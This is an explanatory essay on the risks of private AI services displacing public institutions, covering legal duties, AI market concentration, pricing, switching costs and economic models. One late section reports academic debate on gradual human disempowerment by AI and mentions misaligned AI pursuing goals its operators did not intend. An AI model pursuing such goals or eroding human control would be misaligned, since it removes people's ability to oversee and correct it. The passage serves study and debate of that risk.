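# Risks when private AI services replace public infrastructure and institutions

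## What it means for a private AI service to displace a public function

Governments have long run, or paid for, services that a society wants everyone to have, such as schools, buses, weather warnings, welfare payments and plain answers about the law. Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do parts of the same work. A student can ask a chatbot for help with algebra, a farmer can buy advice based on a private forecast, and a city council can use a commercial AI model to draft its letters. Some of these services are cheaper or better than the public ones, but the companies that sell them can raise the price, change the product or stop selling it. Whether the public gains from the change depends partly on what the public service guaranteed.

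### Public functions and the duties attached to them

A public function is a service that a public body provides or guarantees, with a duty to serve everyone entitled to it. This duty matters more than who owns the provider. The European Commission's *Green paper on services of general interest* (2003), a consultation document on services such as post, energy and transport, explained that EU law puts the same obligations on public and private providers. France also lets a private company run a public service as long as a public body controls it. The service must still be continuous, treat users equally and adapt as society changes, according to CMVRH's *Le service public*, a French ministry's teaching sheet.

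The most basic duty is to serve everyone. The European Commission calls this "universal service", meaning that users throughout a country can get the service at a set quality and an affordable price. The sociologist Paul Starr pointed out in *The Meaning of Privatization* (1988) that American public school systems, unlike private schools, cannot reject applicants. Many public functions also carry a duty of continuity, which requires the provider to keep the service running even when that is expensive or inconvenient.

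Public bodies also owe people a fair process when they make decisions about them. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2016) requires EU institutions to hear a person before taking a measure that would harm them, to let them see their file and to give reasons. In the United States, the leading case is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a proper hearing. The city let recipients send in a written statement beforehand but offered a full hearing only after the money had stopped. The Court ruled this inadequate because an eligible person could lose the means to live while waiting. Before stopping payments, officials had to give notice with detailed reasons and let the recipient argue in person and challenge witnesses. An impartial official then had to decide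 and state the reasons and evidence for the decision. The Court did not extend these requirements to every government benefit. The duties vary with what a person stands to lose, and a change to a bus route does not entitle riders to individual hearings.

Public bodies often fall short of these duties. New York's rules provided for a hearing within ten working days of a request, but the Court noted a concession at oral argument that officials did not meet the time limits. Still, the recipients had a legal right that a court enforced.

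A company's customers have a contract instead. For example, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern individual use of ChatGPT in most countries outside Europe. OpenAI supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that it will be accurate or uninterrupted. It may suspend a user who breaks its rules or whose use could cause harm, and a user who thinks this is a mistake can appeal to the company's support team. It may discontinue the service with advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments, and it must give 30 days' notice before raising subscription prices. Its liability is limited to $100 or the user's last 12 months of payments, whichever is greater, and most disputes go to private arbitration unless the user opts out in time. The terms also forbid people to use the system's output about a person for decisions on matters such as housing, education or employment. Public agencies make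 such decisions every day.

Organizations sign a different agreement. A 2025 version of OpenAI's contract for business customers requires the company to notify a customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. The clause does not entitle the customer to keep the old version.

None of this is unusual for software, and a company with paying customers has good reasons to stay online. The European Commission has said that a legal requirement for continuity may be unnecessary where commercial interest already keeps a service running. Governments can also write stronger duties into a contract or a statute. Where they have not, a person cut off from a private service has lost something they bought and has little standing to demand an explanation.

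### Three routes to displacement

Displacement happens when a private service takes over a public function and, as a result, the public provider shrinks, closes or loses the ability to do the work. Starr's article, written during the privatizations of the 1980s, describes several ways this can happen, three of which matter most for AI. He counted them all as privatization, though the word more often means selling a public asset to a company or transferring it for a long term.

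**Users leave.** People may prefer a private service, or turn to one because the public service is slow or scarce. Starr called this "demand-driven" privatization and noted that it can happen without any cut in the public service, which may only grow more slowly than demand. Climate and weather information shows an early form of it. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a European market of 371 providers. Public institutions dominate the costly groundwork of observation and baseline projections, and private firms mostly turn the results into products such as risk assessments for banks or advice for farmers. Those firms increasingly rely on commercial AI models and rented cloud computing. The public weather bodies have not shrunk as a result, but the last step, delivering information to the people who act on it, has moved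 to private firms.

**The public body contracts the work out**, paying a company to perform a function for which the body stays responsible. UK local councils buy AI tools this way. According to *Fault Lines (2026)*, a study of AI in the public sector, Microsoft has accounted for over £1 billion in contract value since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next supplier, Palantir. Council staff told the researchers that they had few alternatives and that suppliers were slow to add features for local government. Starr saw a general risk that contractors can become powerful claimants on government themselves.

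**Government cuts its own service.** A government may end a program, or let it run down until people find a substitute, which Starr's article calls "privatization by attrition". The nearest AI case is still a plan. According to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026), the Dutch government intends to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 percent, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, as part of a wider push to shrink government with AI. Police and defense are exempt. The cuts would displace a public function if companies' systems ended up doing the work and the ministries could no longer do it themselves.

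Who is responsible for the function afterwards depends on the route. A council that contracts out a service is still accountable to its residents, at least formally. A public weather service that loses users still has a duty to warn everyone, but may find it harder to justify its budget. When a government closes a service because a private one exists, there may no longer be anyone with a duty to provide it. One route can also lead to another, since a public service that loses users becomes easier to cut.

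### The economics of AI supply

A large AI model costs a great deal to train and comparatively little to serve to each additional customer. If a company spends F on training and c on serving each of its N users, its average cost per user is F/N + c. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI prices, puts the training cost of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, at $340 million, which is $340 per user with one million users and $3.40 with 100 million. The running cost c never falls to zero, because every answer uses chips and electricity, but the company with the most users still has a large advantage. For this reason, *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that industries built on AI tend toward concentration.

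The cost of training is also rising. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030 (2026)*, a scenario analysis, estimates that each year the computing power used to train the most advanced models grows about 2.5-fold, while the cost per unit of computing falls by only 10 to 25 percent. At these rates, the cost of training a leading model roughly doubles every year. Few companies can sustain that increase in spending, and hardly any city or ministry could.

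So far, though, these pressures have not produced a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, had described a market with one clear leader in 2023. A little over a year later they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the leader's original GPT-4, and reported that prices barely covered running costs. They still expected economies of scale to push toward concentration later on. Du estimates that the four largest sellers' combined share fell from about 95 percent to 81 percent in the three years to early 2026, and that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du estimates that it fell from 4,558 to 2,086. Du calls that "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500, but the market would still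 be highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800. The shares are rough because Du's main datasets cover models and prices rather than sales.

Prices have fallen much faster than concentration. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Du finds that the price of a million input tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for a better Google model in 2025. Prices for the most capable models have not fallen steadily. A public body that needs an ordinary model can therefore shop around, while one that needs the best available has fewer sellers to choose from and a less predictable bill.

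The last feature is that most customers use the model over the internet, on the provider's machines, so the provider can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. Aldane reported in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* that Anthropic, a leading AI company, disabled access to its newest models in June 2026 on the orders of the US government, which cited national security. The models came back on July 1, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A ministry in another country that builds a service on an American model therefore depends on the US government as well as on the company.

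Open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that others can run them on their own machines, remove that risk because nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry already holds. *Memory Scarcity* puts their development cost at about a thousandth of that of the leading closed models. Papers disagree about how far this frees a public body. *AI as Public Infrastructure* (İbrahimov, 2025) argues that autonomy is out of reach for small and mid-sized states, which should aim for "governed dependence", meaning that they import the most advanced systems on terms that fit their own priorities and their ability to check them. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI-based public services ran on local machines with modest budgets. Both can be right if most public services do not need the most advanced model, though that need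 will vary by service.

### What the public can lose

At least three things can go wrong when a private AI service displaces a public function, and each has its own remedy. Critics often describe these problems as a general loss of control.

Lost accountability means that a person harmed by a decision can no longer get reasons, an appeal or compensation from someone responsible. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech (2026)*, a study of human rights in the EU, places the greatest risk where four conditions meet: the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. The provider's size alone is not one of these conditions, and neither is error, because a person can be wronged by a correct decision that no one will explain. Rights to reasons and appeal would address this, whoever runs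 the system.

Lost resilience means that if the provider fails, the service may fail too, with nothing to take its place. Larosa and colleagues see this risk in privately run climate services, where no public authority owns, audits or can guarantee the systems that deliver information to users. A town whose flood advice has gone offline needs a second supplier or a working public service in reserve, because a right of appeal would not restore the advice.

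Oversight is a public body's ability to check what a system does and correct it. A government can lose this ability while remaining fully responsible in law. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human reviewing the work of AI. Switching to a government-owned model would not solve that problem, since someone would still have to check its work.

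### Three views of displacement

People who worry about displacement argue that it creates dependence because the public service declines as its users leave, and the provider can then demand better terms from customers who have nowhere else to go. Economists call this problem hold-up. The campaign group Privacy International asks in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* whether public services are becoming "private black boxes".

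Defenders of private provision argue that the new services are an improvement and that competition deters companies from treating people badly, because they would lose customers. *The urban right to AI (2026)* sets out this argument and objects that residents often cannot opt out of the AI in their public services. Evidence from older industries gives the defenders some support. The European Commission found that between 1996 and 2002, as markets opened, a standard basket of phone calls or electricity cost the poorest consumers a smaller share of their income in most member states.

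Others want government to set the terms, either through a public option, which government runs or guarantees in competition with private services, or by regulating AI providers as utilities, with price limits and a duty to serve. For climate services, Larosa and colleagues propose keeping the core data and early warnings on public infrastructure while private firms compete to build specialized products on top of it.

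## The case that private services leave the public dependent

People who fear dependence usually describe a public service in decline. A company enters the market charging less than its costs, and some users of the public service leave. The public service then has less money and gets worse, so more users leave. Those who leave early are often the ones who would have complained, so officials hear less about the decline. Eventually the public body lays off its staff and pays the company to do the work. The company can then raise its price and spend less on anything the contract does not mention.

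Each of these steps requires conditions that hold for only some public functions. The steps can also happen separately. For example, a ministry that contracts out its paperwork may end up with an expensive supplier without losing any users to a competitor.

### Pricing below cost

A company can sell a service for less than it costs to provide if investors cover the loss in the hope of later profits, or if the company covers it with profits from another business. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can afford to lose money on AI because they also rent out the computers on which AI runs, so much of what AI developers spend on computing comes back to them as revenue. By the institute's account, Microsoft gave OpenAI cloud computing at a fraction of the cost, and in return OpenAI committed billions of dollars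 to Microsoft's cloud and promised it a share of future revenue. The large companies can also add AI to products that people already use, as Google did when it built its Gemini model into its search engine.

A price that is below cost once training is counted can still cover the cost of running the model for each user. Each new customer then reduces the company's loss, and the company could keep running its existing model if investors withdrew. A price below the running cost is harder to sustain because each new customer adds to the loss. At least one AI price seems to have been that low. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them more than expected. Korinek and Vipra's finding that prices barely covered running costs suggests that much of the market was close to losing money on each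 user in 2024.

A city could lose money by replacing its own service with a private one sold below cost. Suppose a city's tutoring program costs $7 a month per student. A company spends $8 a month on each student but charges $5, so the city closes its program, even though it costs less to run, and buys the company's service for 100,000 students. The company loses $300,000 a month, or $10.8 million over three years. To recover that loss over the next three years with the same number of students, it must charge $11. Compared with keeping its own program, the city saves $7.2 million in the first three years and pays $14.4 million more in the next three.

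The plan works only if the company can raise its price later. It fails if the city can restart its own program cheaply, or if a competitor offers tutoring at a little over $8. The US Supreme Court set a similar condition for antitrust liability in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), where it held that a low price is unlawful only if it is below an appropriate measure of the seller's cost and the seller has a realistic prospect of recovering its losses afterwards.

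Falling costs could also make the price increase unnecessary. If the company's running cost drops from $8 to $4 within two years, it makes money at $5 and the city keeps its cheap tutoring. This could well happen with a service that does not need the newest model, given how far the price of ordinary models has fallen.

Many public services are free, so companies cannot undercut them, but investors' money makes more convenient private services cheap enough to try. A student who can get help from a free chatbot at midnight may stop going to the school's free tutoring hour at four o'clock.

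### The frequency loop

Losing users can make a public service worse for those who stay. The best-known analysis of this problem, Mohring's *Optimization and Scale Economies in Urban Bus Transportation* (1971), began with a familiar complaint about city transit, that "fewer riders lead to less frequent service leads to fewer riders". Mohring explained it by counting passengers' time as part of the cost of a trip. Suppose a bus comes every 20 minutes, the number of riders doubles, and the company doubles the number of buses. The company's cost per passenger and the time on board stay the same, but the average wait falls from ten minutes to five. Each additional rider therefore makes the service slightly better for everyone else. Economists now call this the Mohring effect, which Silva (2022) defines as the fall in all users' waiting costs when an operator meets higher demand with more frequent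 service.

Mohring concluded that fares alone should not pay for buses, since riders ignore the benefit to others when deciding whether to take the bus. Using schedules from Minneapolis and its suburbs, he estimated that the right subsidy was about 10.7 cents per passenger, at a time when the basic fare was 30 cents. The estimate is rough because he valued an hour of waiting at $1, a number he admitted choosing arbitrarily.

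The loop also runs in reverse. For example, suppose a route runs 6 buses an hour at $100 each, for a total of $600. Its 240 riders an hour pay $1.50 each, or $360 in all, and the city covers the remaining $240. The example assumes that ridership varies with the square root of frequency, so a route with a quarter of the buses would keep half of its riders. (Mohring's own square-root rule is about how many buses an operator should run as demand changes.) Now suppose a rival, such as a ride-hailing company, takes 10 percent of the riders.

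With 216 riders, fares bring in $324. If the subsidy stays at $240, the city can pay for 5.64 buses an hour. Fewer buses mean longer waits, so ridership falls to about 209, fare revenue falls again, and the city cuts service a little more. If the subsidy is instead $1 per rider, each cut is deeper.

| | Buses an hour, fixed subsidy | Riders, fixed subsidy | Buses an hour, subsidy of $1 per rider | Riders, subsidy of $1 per rider |
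|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival | 6 | 240 | 6 | 240 |
| Rival takes 10% | 6 | 216 | 6 | 216 |
| After first cut | 5.64 | 209 | 5.40 | 205 |
| After second cut | 5.54 | 208 | 5.12 | 200 |
| After third cut | 5.51 | 207 | 4.99 | 197 |
| Where it settles | 5.50 | 207 | 4.86 | 194 |

The end point is where cost equals income. If x is the square root of the new frequency divided by the old one, the service costs 600x² and fares bring in 324x. With a fixed subsidy of $240, 600x² = 324x + 240, which gives x ≈ 0.958 and about 207 riders, a loss of 14 percent. With a subsidy of $1 per rider, 600x² = 540x, which gives x = 0.9 and 194 riders, a loss of 19 percent.

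The loop therefore makes the initial loss larger but does not end the service, because each round of cuts is smaller than the one before. For small losses, the total is roughly the initial loss divided by 1 − εs, where ε measures how strongly ridership responds to frequency (½ here) and s is the share of the budget that rises and falls with ridership. With a fixed subsidy, s is 0.6, because fares pay 60 percent of the cost. If ε were ¼, the 10 percent loss would grow to about 12 percent, and if it were ¾, to about 17 percent. The spiral would continue until the buses stopped only if εs reached 1. For that, the whole budget would have to depend on ridership, and ridership would have to fall by at least the same percentage as service.

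A city can also stop the loop by spending an extra $36 an hour to keep all 6 buses running for the remaining 216 riders. But elected officials may treat the loss of a fifth of a route's riders as a reason to cancel it, even when the arithmetic alone would not end the service. Finding out how many riders ride-hailing took from buses requires measurement.

Economists disagree about whether the Mohring effect justifies public subsidies. Van Reeven's *Subsidisation of Urban Public Transport and the Mohring Effect* (2008) argues that it does not justify a general subsidy. In his model, a profit-seeking operator recognizes that frequent buses attract riders and runs at least as many as would be best for society. Other transport economists replied that this result depends on a strong assumption about demand. When they made the assumption slightly more realistic, the private operator ran too few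 buses, which again justified a subsidy.

The loop can occur only when a service's quality depends on how many people use it and its budget falls as they leave. Schools often meet both conditions. Many receive money per student, but their buildings and timetables cost about the same however many enroll, so a school that loses a tenth of its students may have to drop a subject, which gives other families a reason to leave. A weather forecast is different because its cost and accuracy don't depend on how many people read it.

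### Who leaves first

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave a different reason why a public service may get worse after a competitor arrives. When quality declines, people can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Economists usually expect exit to discipline a poor provider, but Hirschman had seen a case in Nigeria where it did not.

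The Nigerian railway carried peanuts from the north of the country to ports some 800 miles away. Trains should have had the advantage over that distance with such bulky cargo, but they were losing business to trucks, and the railway did not improve in response. Hirschman argued that its managers could count on the national treasury to cover their losses, so losing customers hurt them less than an angry public would have. The customers with the most reason to be angry had already switched to trucks. Without trucks, they would have had to fight for a better railway. Hirschman thought public schools could decline in the same way when the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

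Something similar could happen to a council's advice line. Suppose residents with complicated questions start asking a commercial chatbot instead. Some of them would have found a mistake in the council's guidance and insisted that someone correct it. Without them, the mistake remains for the people who still rely on the council, and staff may even take the drop in complaints as good news.

Hirschman's argument depends on who leaves. He linked the loss of the most demanding users to an alternative that is better and more expensive, like a private school. A cheap AI service may instead attract, for example, people who could never afford a lawyer or a tutor, while the users with the most time, money and confidence to complain may stay. People who leave do not always stop complaining, either. Hirschman pointed out that nobody can fully exit from a public good, since a parent who takes a child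 out of the local school still lives among the people it educates. That parent also still votes and pays taxes.

His argument also fits awkwardly with the frequency loop. The loop does the most damage when the budget falls along with the number of users, but managers can most easily ignore departing users when the budget does not fall, as in Nigeria. A city that protects its bus service with a fixed subsidy therefore limits the loop but makes managers more likely to ignore departing users. Both problems can still occur in one service if, for example, the budget falls slowly and the managers believe that someone will eventually rescue them.

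### Lost skills and hold-up

A public body that pays a company to do its work gradually loses the ability to do it. Employees who ran the old system retire or move on, and nobody replaces them. The body's records end up in the company's formats, and new staff learn only the company's software. Outsourcing building maintenance has the same effect, but AI makes the loss greater. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025), an Austrian policy analysis of the US government, argues that agencies outsource AI systems because they are too complex to build, and that the same complexity then prevents agencies from auditing or reproducing them.

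A company can use a government's dependence on it in the next negotiation, a problem known as hold-up. The economist Oliver Williamson explained how this can happen even after fair competition for the original contract. The winner learns the buyer's needs, installs its equipment and trains the buyer's staff, so competitors are at a disadvantage when the contract comes up for renewal. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation". In a 1976 study, he described how Oakland, California, awarded a cable television franchise to a low bidder that later asked for easier terms. The city largely agreed, because the alternative was to start again.

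The amount a company can extract from a buyer depends on the buyer's switching cost, meaning the money, time and lost quality involved in moving to another provider. Suppose a public body can buy an equally good service elsewhere for $10 million a year, but moving would cost a one-time $12 million for new software, retraining and a period of running two systems in parallel. Spread over four years, the move would add $3 million a year to the price of the new service. The current provider can therefore charge up to $13 million a year before the body would save money over that period by leaving.

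The ceiling on the provider's price depends on how many years ahead officials plan. If they plan only two years ahead, the $12 million one-time cost of moving comes to $6 million a year, and the ceiling rises to $16 million. If one year's budget must cover the whole cost and officials look no further than that year, the provider could charge up to $22 million. Many public bodies budget one year at a time, which leaves them more exposed than a company that can borrow to pay for the move.

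Losing skilled staff also raises the ceiling on what the provider can charge. If the public body has let go of everyone who understood the old system, switching might cost $20 million, and the four-year ceiling becomes $15 million a year. If it has instead kept a small team that could take the work back at a total cost of $11 million a year, the provider cannot charge more than that. In the original example, keeping the team would be worth up to $2 million a year even if it never took the work back, a benefit that a budget office will miss if it sees the team only as duplicate staff.

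Several things can weaken the provider's position. A long fixed-price contract delays price increases, and a company that wants other public customers may not want to be known for overcharging one. Open-weight models lower the cost of switching, because a public body with its own copy of a model can hire someone else to run it, but it would still have to convert its records and retrain its staff. Public bodies seldom publish what a switch costs them, although the Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has given some idea.

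Bidders can also anticipate the later profit. A company that expects to collect an extra $3 million a year for four years could offer up to $12 million in discounts to win the contract, which is another explanation for low introductory prices in AI. If competition for the contract is strong, the discount may make up for the higher prices later. But the public body has to save the money until then, and the officials who benefit from the low price will often have left office before it rises.

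Späth and Molinero Junior think that dependence also gives companies political influence. In what they call the "privatization-dependency loop", agencies outsource difficult work and come to depend on the companies that do it. Those companies gain leverage over policy, which they use to win the next round of contracts. Späth and Molinero Junior contrast them with the United Fruit Company, which dominated parts of Central America, and with the oil companies that shaped American foreign policy. The US government never needed those earlier companies to run its own offices, whereas today's technology companies supply the systems that agencies use to communicate and keep records.

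The evidence is better for some parts of this loop than for others. Späth and Molinero Junior cite, for example, a 2021 study which found that most faculty who had disclosed their funding at four major North American universities had received money from large technology companies. This shows that the companies have the means to influence debate, but not that an agency bought more from a company because of that influence. An agency might also return to the same supplier because its product is the best one. Späth and Molinero Junior acknowledge that the influence is hard to measure.

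### Quality that the contract leaves out

Even if the price never rises, the service can get worse. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny start from the premise that no contract can describe everything that matters about a service. A prison contract can specify the number of beds and meals, but it is much harder to specify how a guard should calm down a fight. Whoever owns the prison decides whatever the contract leaves open.

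In their model, a manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers the value of the service by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving the service, which adds β(i) to its value. Effort itself costs one dollar per unit. Society does best when the last dollar of each kind of effort returns exactly a dollar of benefit:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

A private owner keeps the whole saving and does not bear the loss of quality, so the owner cuts costs too far, until c′(e) = 1. The owner also improves the service too little, stopping at ½β′(i) = 1, because the government must agree to pay for any improvement and, in the model, the two sides split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change and is easier to replace, so the manager receives only a fraction λ of that half. The manager therefore puts too little effort into both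 cutting costs and improving quality, stopping when (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

In an invented example, a change to a benefits helpline takes $1 million of effort, saves $2 million and makes the service worth $1.5 million less to callers. A private owner gains $1 million and callers lose $1.5 million, so together they are $0.5 million worse off. A public manager has no reason to make this change. A second change also takes $1 million of effort but raises the value of the service by $3 million. A private owner would receive half of that, $1.5 million, and would make the change, while a public manager with a λ of one half would receive only $0.75 million and would not. Private ownership is therefore worse for the first change and better for the second.

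For this reason, the model supports public provision only in some cases. Hart and his coauthors concluded that the case for it is strongest when cost-cutting can badly damage quality in ways a contract cannot prevent, when improvements matter little, and when corruption in government purchasing is severe. They thought prisons, especially maximum-security ones, came fairly close to this description. Garbage collection did not, because a city can easily see whether the garbage is gone and hire another company if it is not.

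The company that runs an AI helpline might move callers to a smaller, cheaper model or make it harder to reach a person. Most callers would get the same answer as before, but those with unusual cases would get a worse one without knowing it. A contract can limit waiting times and error rates, but it is hard to write down everything a conscientious clerk does, such as mentioning a second benefit that the caller never asked about. OpenAI's agreement with business customers requires notice when an update "materially" reduces what the service can do, which leaves room for argument about what counts as material.

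On the other hand, a buyer can test an AI system more thoroughly than it can test a prison. A public body could send the same thousand questions to a helpline every week and compare the answers, including those for rare cases and in less common languages. It could then write quality standards into the contract that were never practical for human staff. But it would need people who know what a good answer looks like, and it may have let them go when it outsourced the work.

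### Institutions that no longer need people

All of these steps assume that the government wants to serve the public but has become worse at it. A more radical argument looks at why governments serve people at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence large institutions partly through explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its orders, and each of these groups can refuse. If AI does more of this work, institutions lose that reason to take people's interests into account. They add that losses of influence in one area can cause losses in another, since economic power affects politics and culture, and that the result could be permanent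 even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, applied the argument to democracy in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed educated and productive people to compete with other states. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. This implies that a government would have less reason to maintain schools and clinics for people whose work it no longer needed.

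The argument holds only if AI replaces most human work and votes also lose their force. Governments already spend heavily on people who do not work, above all pensioners, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and his coauthors could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and that no modern democracy has had to manage without workers. The example is therefore evidence that votes can protect people who are not economically useful, but it leaves open how long that protection would last if hardly anyone were economically useful.

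Critics have also asked why people would let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and changes of opinion, all of which have altered the course of earlier technologies. Jedlička thinks a smooth decline without serious opposition is unlikely, but does not claim that resistance would succeed. In his interview, Duvenaud expected voters to elect politicians who promised to keep humans in charge, but thought competition with other countries would stop them from keeping that promise. He also worried that a government facing millions of unemployed people with time to protest might restrict the right to protest.

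*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, makes the main objection. It accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income they produce goes to those owners, and governments could tax it and share it out. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and there would be few enough of them to coordinate to prevent it. On this view, the likely outcome is an extreme concentration of power among a few people, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their operators did not intend. The notes estimate that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or misalignment. They also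 suggest that a slow process would leave time to respond.

Duvenaud replies that legal ownership may not last. The English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and could see the new industries growing, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings once owned everything and became figureheads. People who produce nothing and do not understand the economy they own would depend on others to respect their property, and would have no wages to fall back on if others stopped. The comparison with kings is open to question, since Charles I of England was executed after losing a war and James II fled an invasion, which looks more like an open struggle than a gradual loss of control. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep at least a small share of the wealth.

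Much of this disagreement makes little difference to someone who relies on a public clinic or a bus. If the critics are right that a few owners and officials would keep control, everyone else would still depend on them for services. They would also have less bargaining power than the Nigerian railway customers Hirschman described, who could ship their peanuts by truck instead.

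## The case that private services are an improvement and competition limits dependence

Defenders of private provision argue that people leave a public service because they have found something better, and that companies offer something better because they can keep the profit. If a company later charges too much, a rival can charge less. On this account, it is hard to explain why a public body would be stuck with an overpriced provider.

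### When private ownership does better

Andrei Shleifer, one of the three economists who developed the model of prisons and garbage collection, made the general case for private ownership in *State versus Private Ownership* (1998). His main argument was that private owners have more reason to innovate than public employees do. He thought that economists who favored public ownership in the 1930s and 1940s had missed this because they focused on prices.

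Shleifer preferred public ownership only where four conditions all hold. As in the earlier model, cost-cutting must threaten quality and innovation must matter little. Competition must also be too weak for customers to choose effectively, and companies must have little reputation to lose. Few services meet all four conditions. A private school that hires worse teachers loses students, and a contractor that wants the next contract has a reason not to skimp on the current one. Where a profit-seeking owner would still be tempted to cut quality, a private nonprofit has less to gain from doing so. He also pointed out that governments use the organizations they own to reward supporters with jobs, which further weakens the case for public ownership.

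Innovation matters a great deal in AI, which puts most AI services on the private side of his line. But users do not always have a choice of provider. A student who dislikes one tutoring app can try another, but a person claiming welfare payments cannot pick a different benefits office. If the office's automated helpline is bad, only the officials who bought it can replace it, and they know what it costs but hear few of the calls. Government could sometimes let users choose, for example by giving them vouchers for tutoring. It could hardly do so for decisions about benefits, which one authority has to make for everyone under the same rules.

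### The threat of entry

A company without rivals may still behave well if one could enter its market. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, considered a market where entry is completely free and exit costs nothing. Free entry here means that a newcomer's methods are as good as the existing company's and customers think as well of its product. Costless exit means that a newcomer can recover whatever it spent to enter.

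The tutoring company from the earlier example sold below cost until the city closed its own program, and it now wants to charge $11 a month per student for a service that costs $8 to provide. A newcomer with the same costs could offer $10, take all 100,000 students, earn $200,000 a month and leave as soon as the first company cut its price. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. Any profit above the normal return attracts such entrants, and so does any waste, since a more efficient newcomer could undercut the wasteful company. He concluded that predatory pricing cannot work in such a market, even if there is only one seller.

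Baumol presented this as a benchmark and wrote that real markets are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable". Modest entry costs change the result. Suppose the newcomer must spend $5.4 million, which it can never recover, to fit its tutor to the city's curriculum and pass security checks. If c is the monthly cost per student, S the unrecoverable spending, N the number of students and T the number of months the newcomer can count on keeping them, the existing company can charge up to

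c + S/(N × T)

before entry becomes worthwhile. With a three-year contract, that is $8 + $5.4 million/3.6 million, or $9.50. The company would then recover only half of the $10.8 million it lost while selling below cost. With a one-year contract the limit is $12.50, and the plan to charge $11 succeeds. The city's own switching costs would raise the limit in both cases.

Airlines were once the favorite example of a contestable market because a plane can move to another route overnight. Severin Borenstein's *Hubs and High Fares* (1989) found that airlines charged more at airports they dominated, which suggests that potential rivals restrained prices less than actual ones did.

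### How easily a rival can enter

Training a leading AI model is close to the opposite of what Baumol described. A company that leaves the market can't recover what it spent on training, and its model loses much of its value when a better one appears a few months later. But a company can sell an AI service without training a model. It can download an open-weight one, rent chips to run it, and stop renting if the business fails. How much this threatens the large companies depends on how good the open-weight models are.

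Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index and put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

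Some tests show a wider gap, including the cybersecurity tasks in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests may be the better guide to everyday use, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

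Even a ten-month delay makes little difference to a council helpline, since last year's models can answer questions about parking permits. It matters more to an agency defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest models. A government that will not use a Chinese model also waits about twice as long, by Raschka's figures. The supply of open-weight models is not guaranteed, because companies publish them by choice and governments can restrict them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the organization behind Firefox, mentions that Washington had recently debated a ban and decided against it.

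### What has happened to prices

The fall in AI prices is the best evidence that competition is working. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used token counts to calculate what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming. They compared models with similar scores between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their figure is lower partly because they counted the extra tokens that newer models use to reach an answer.

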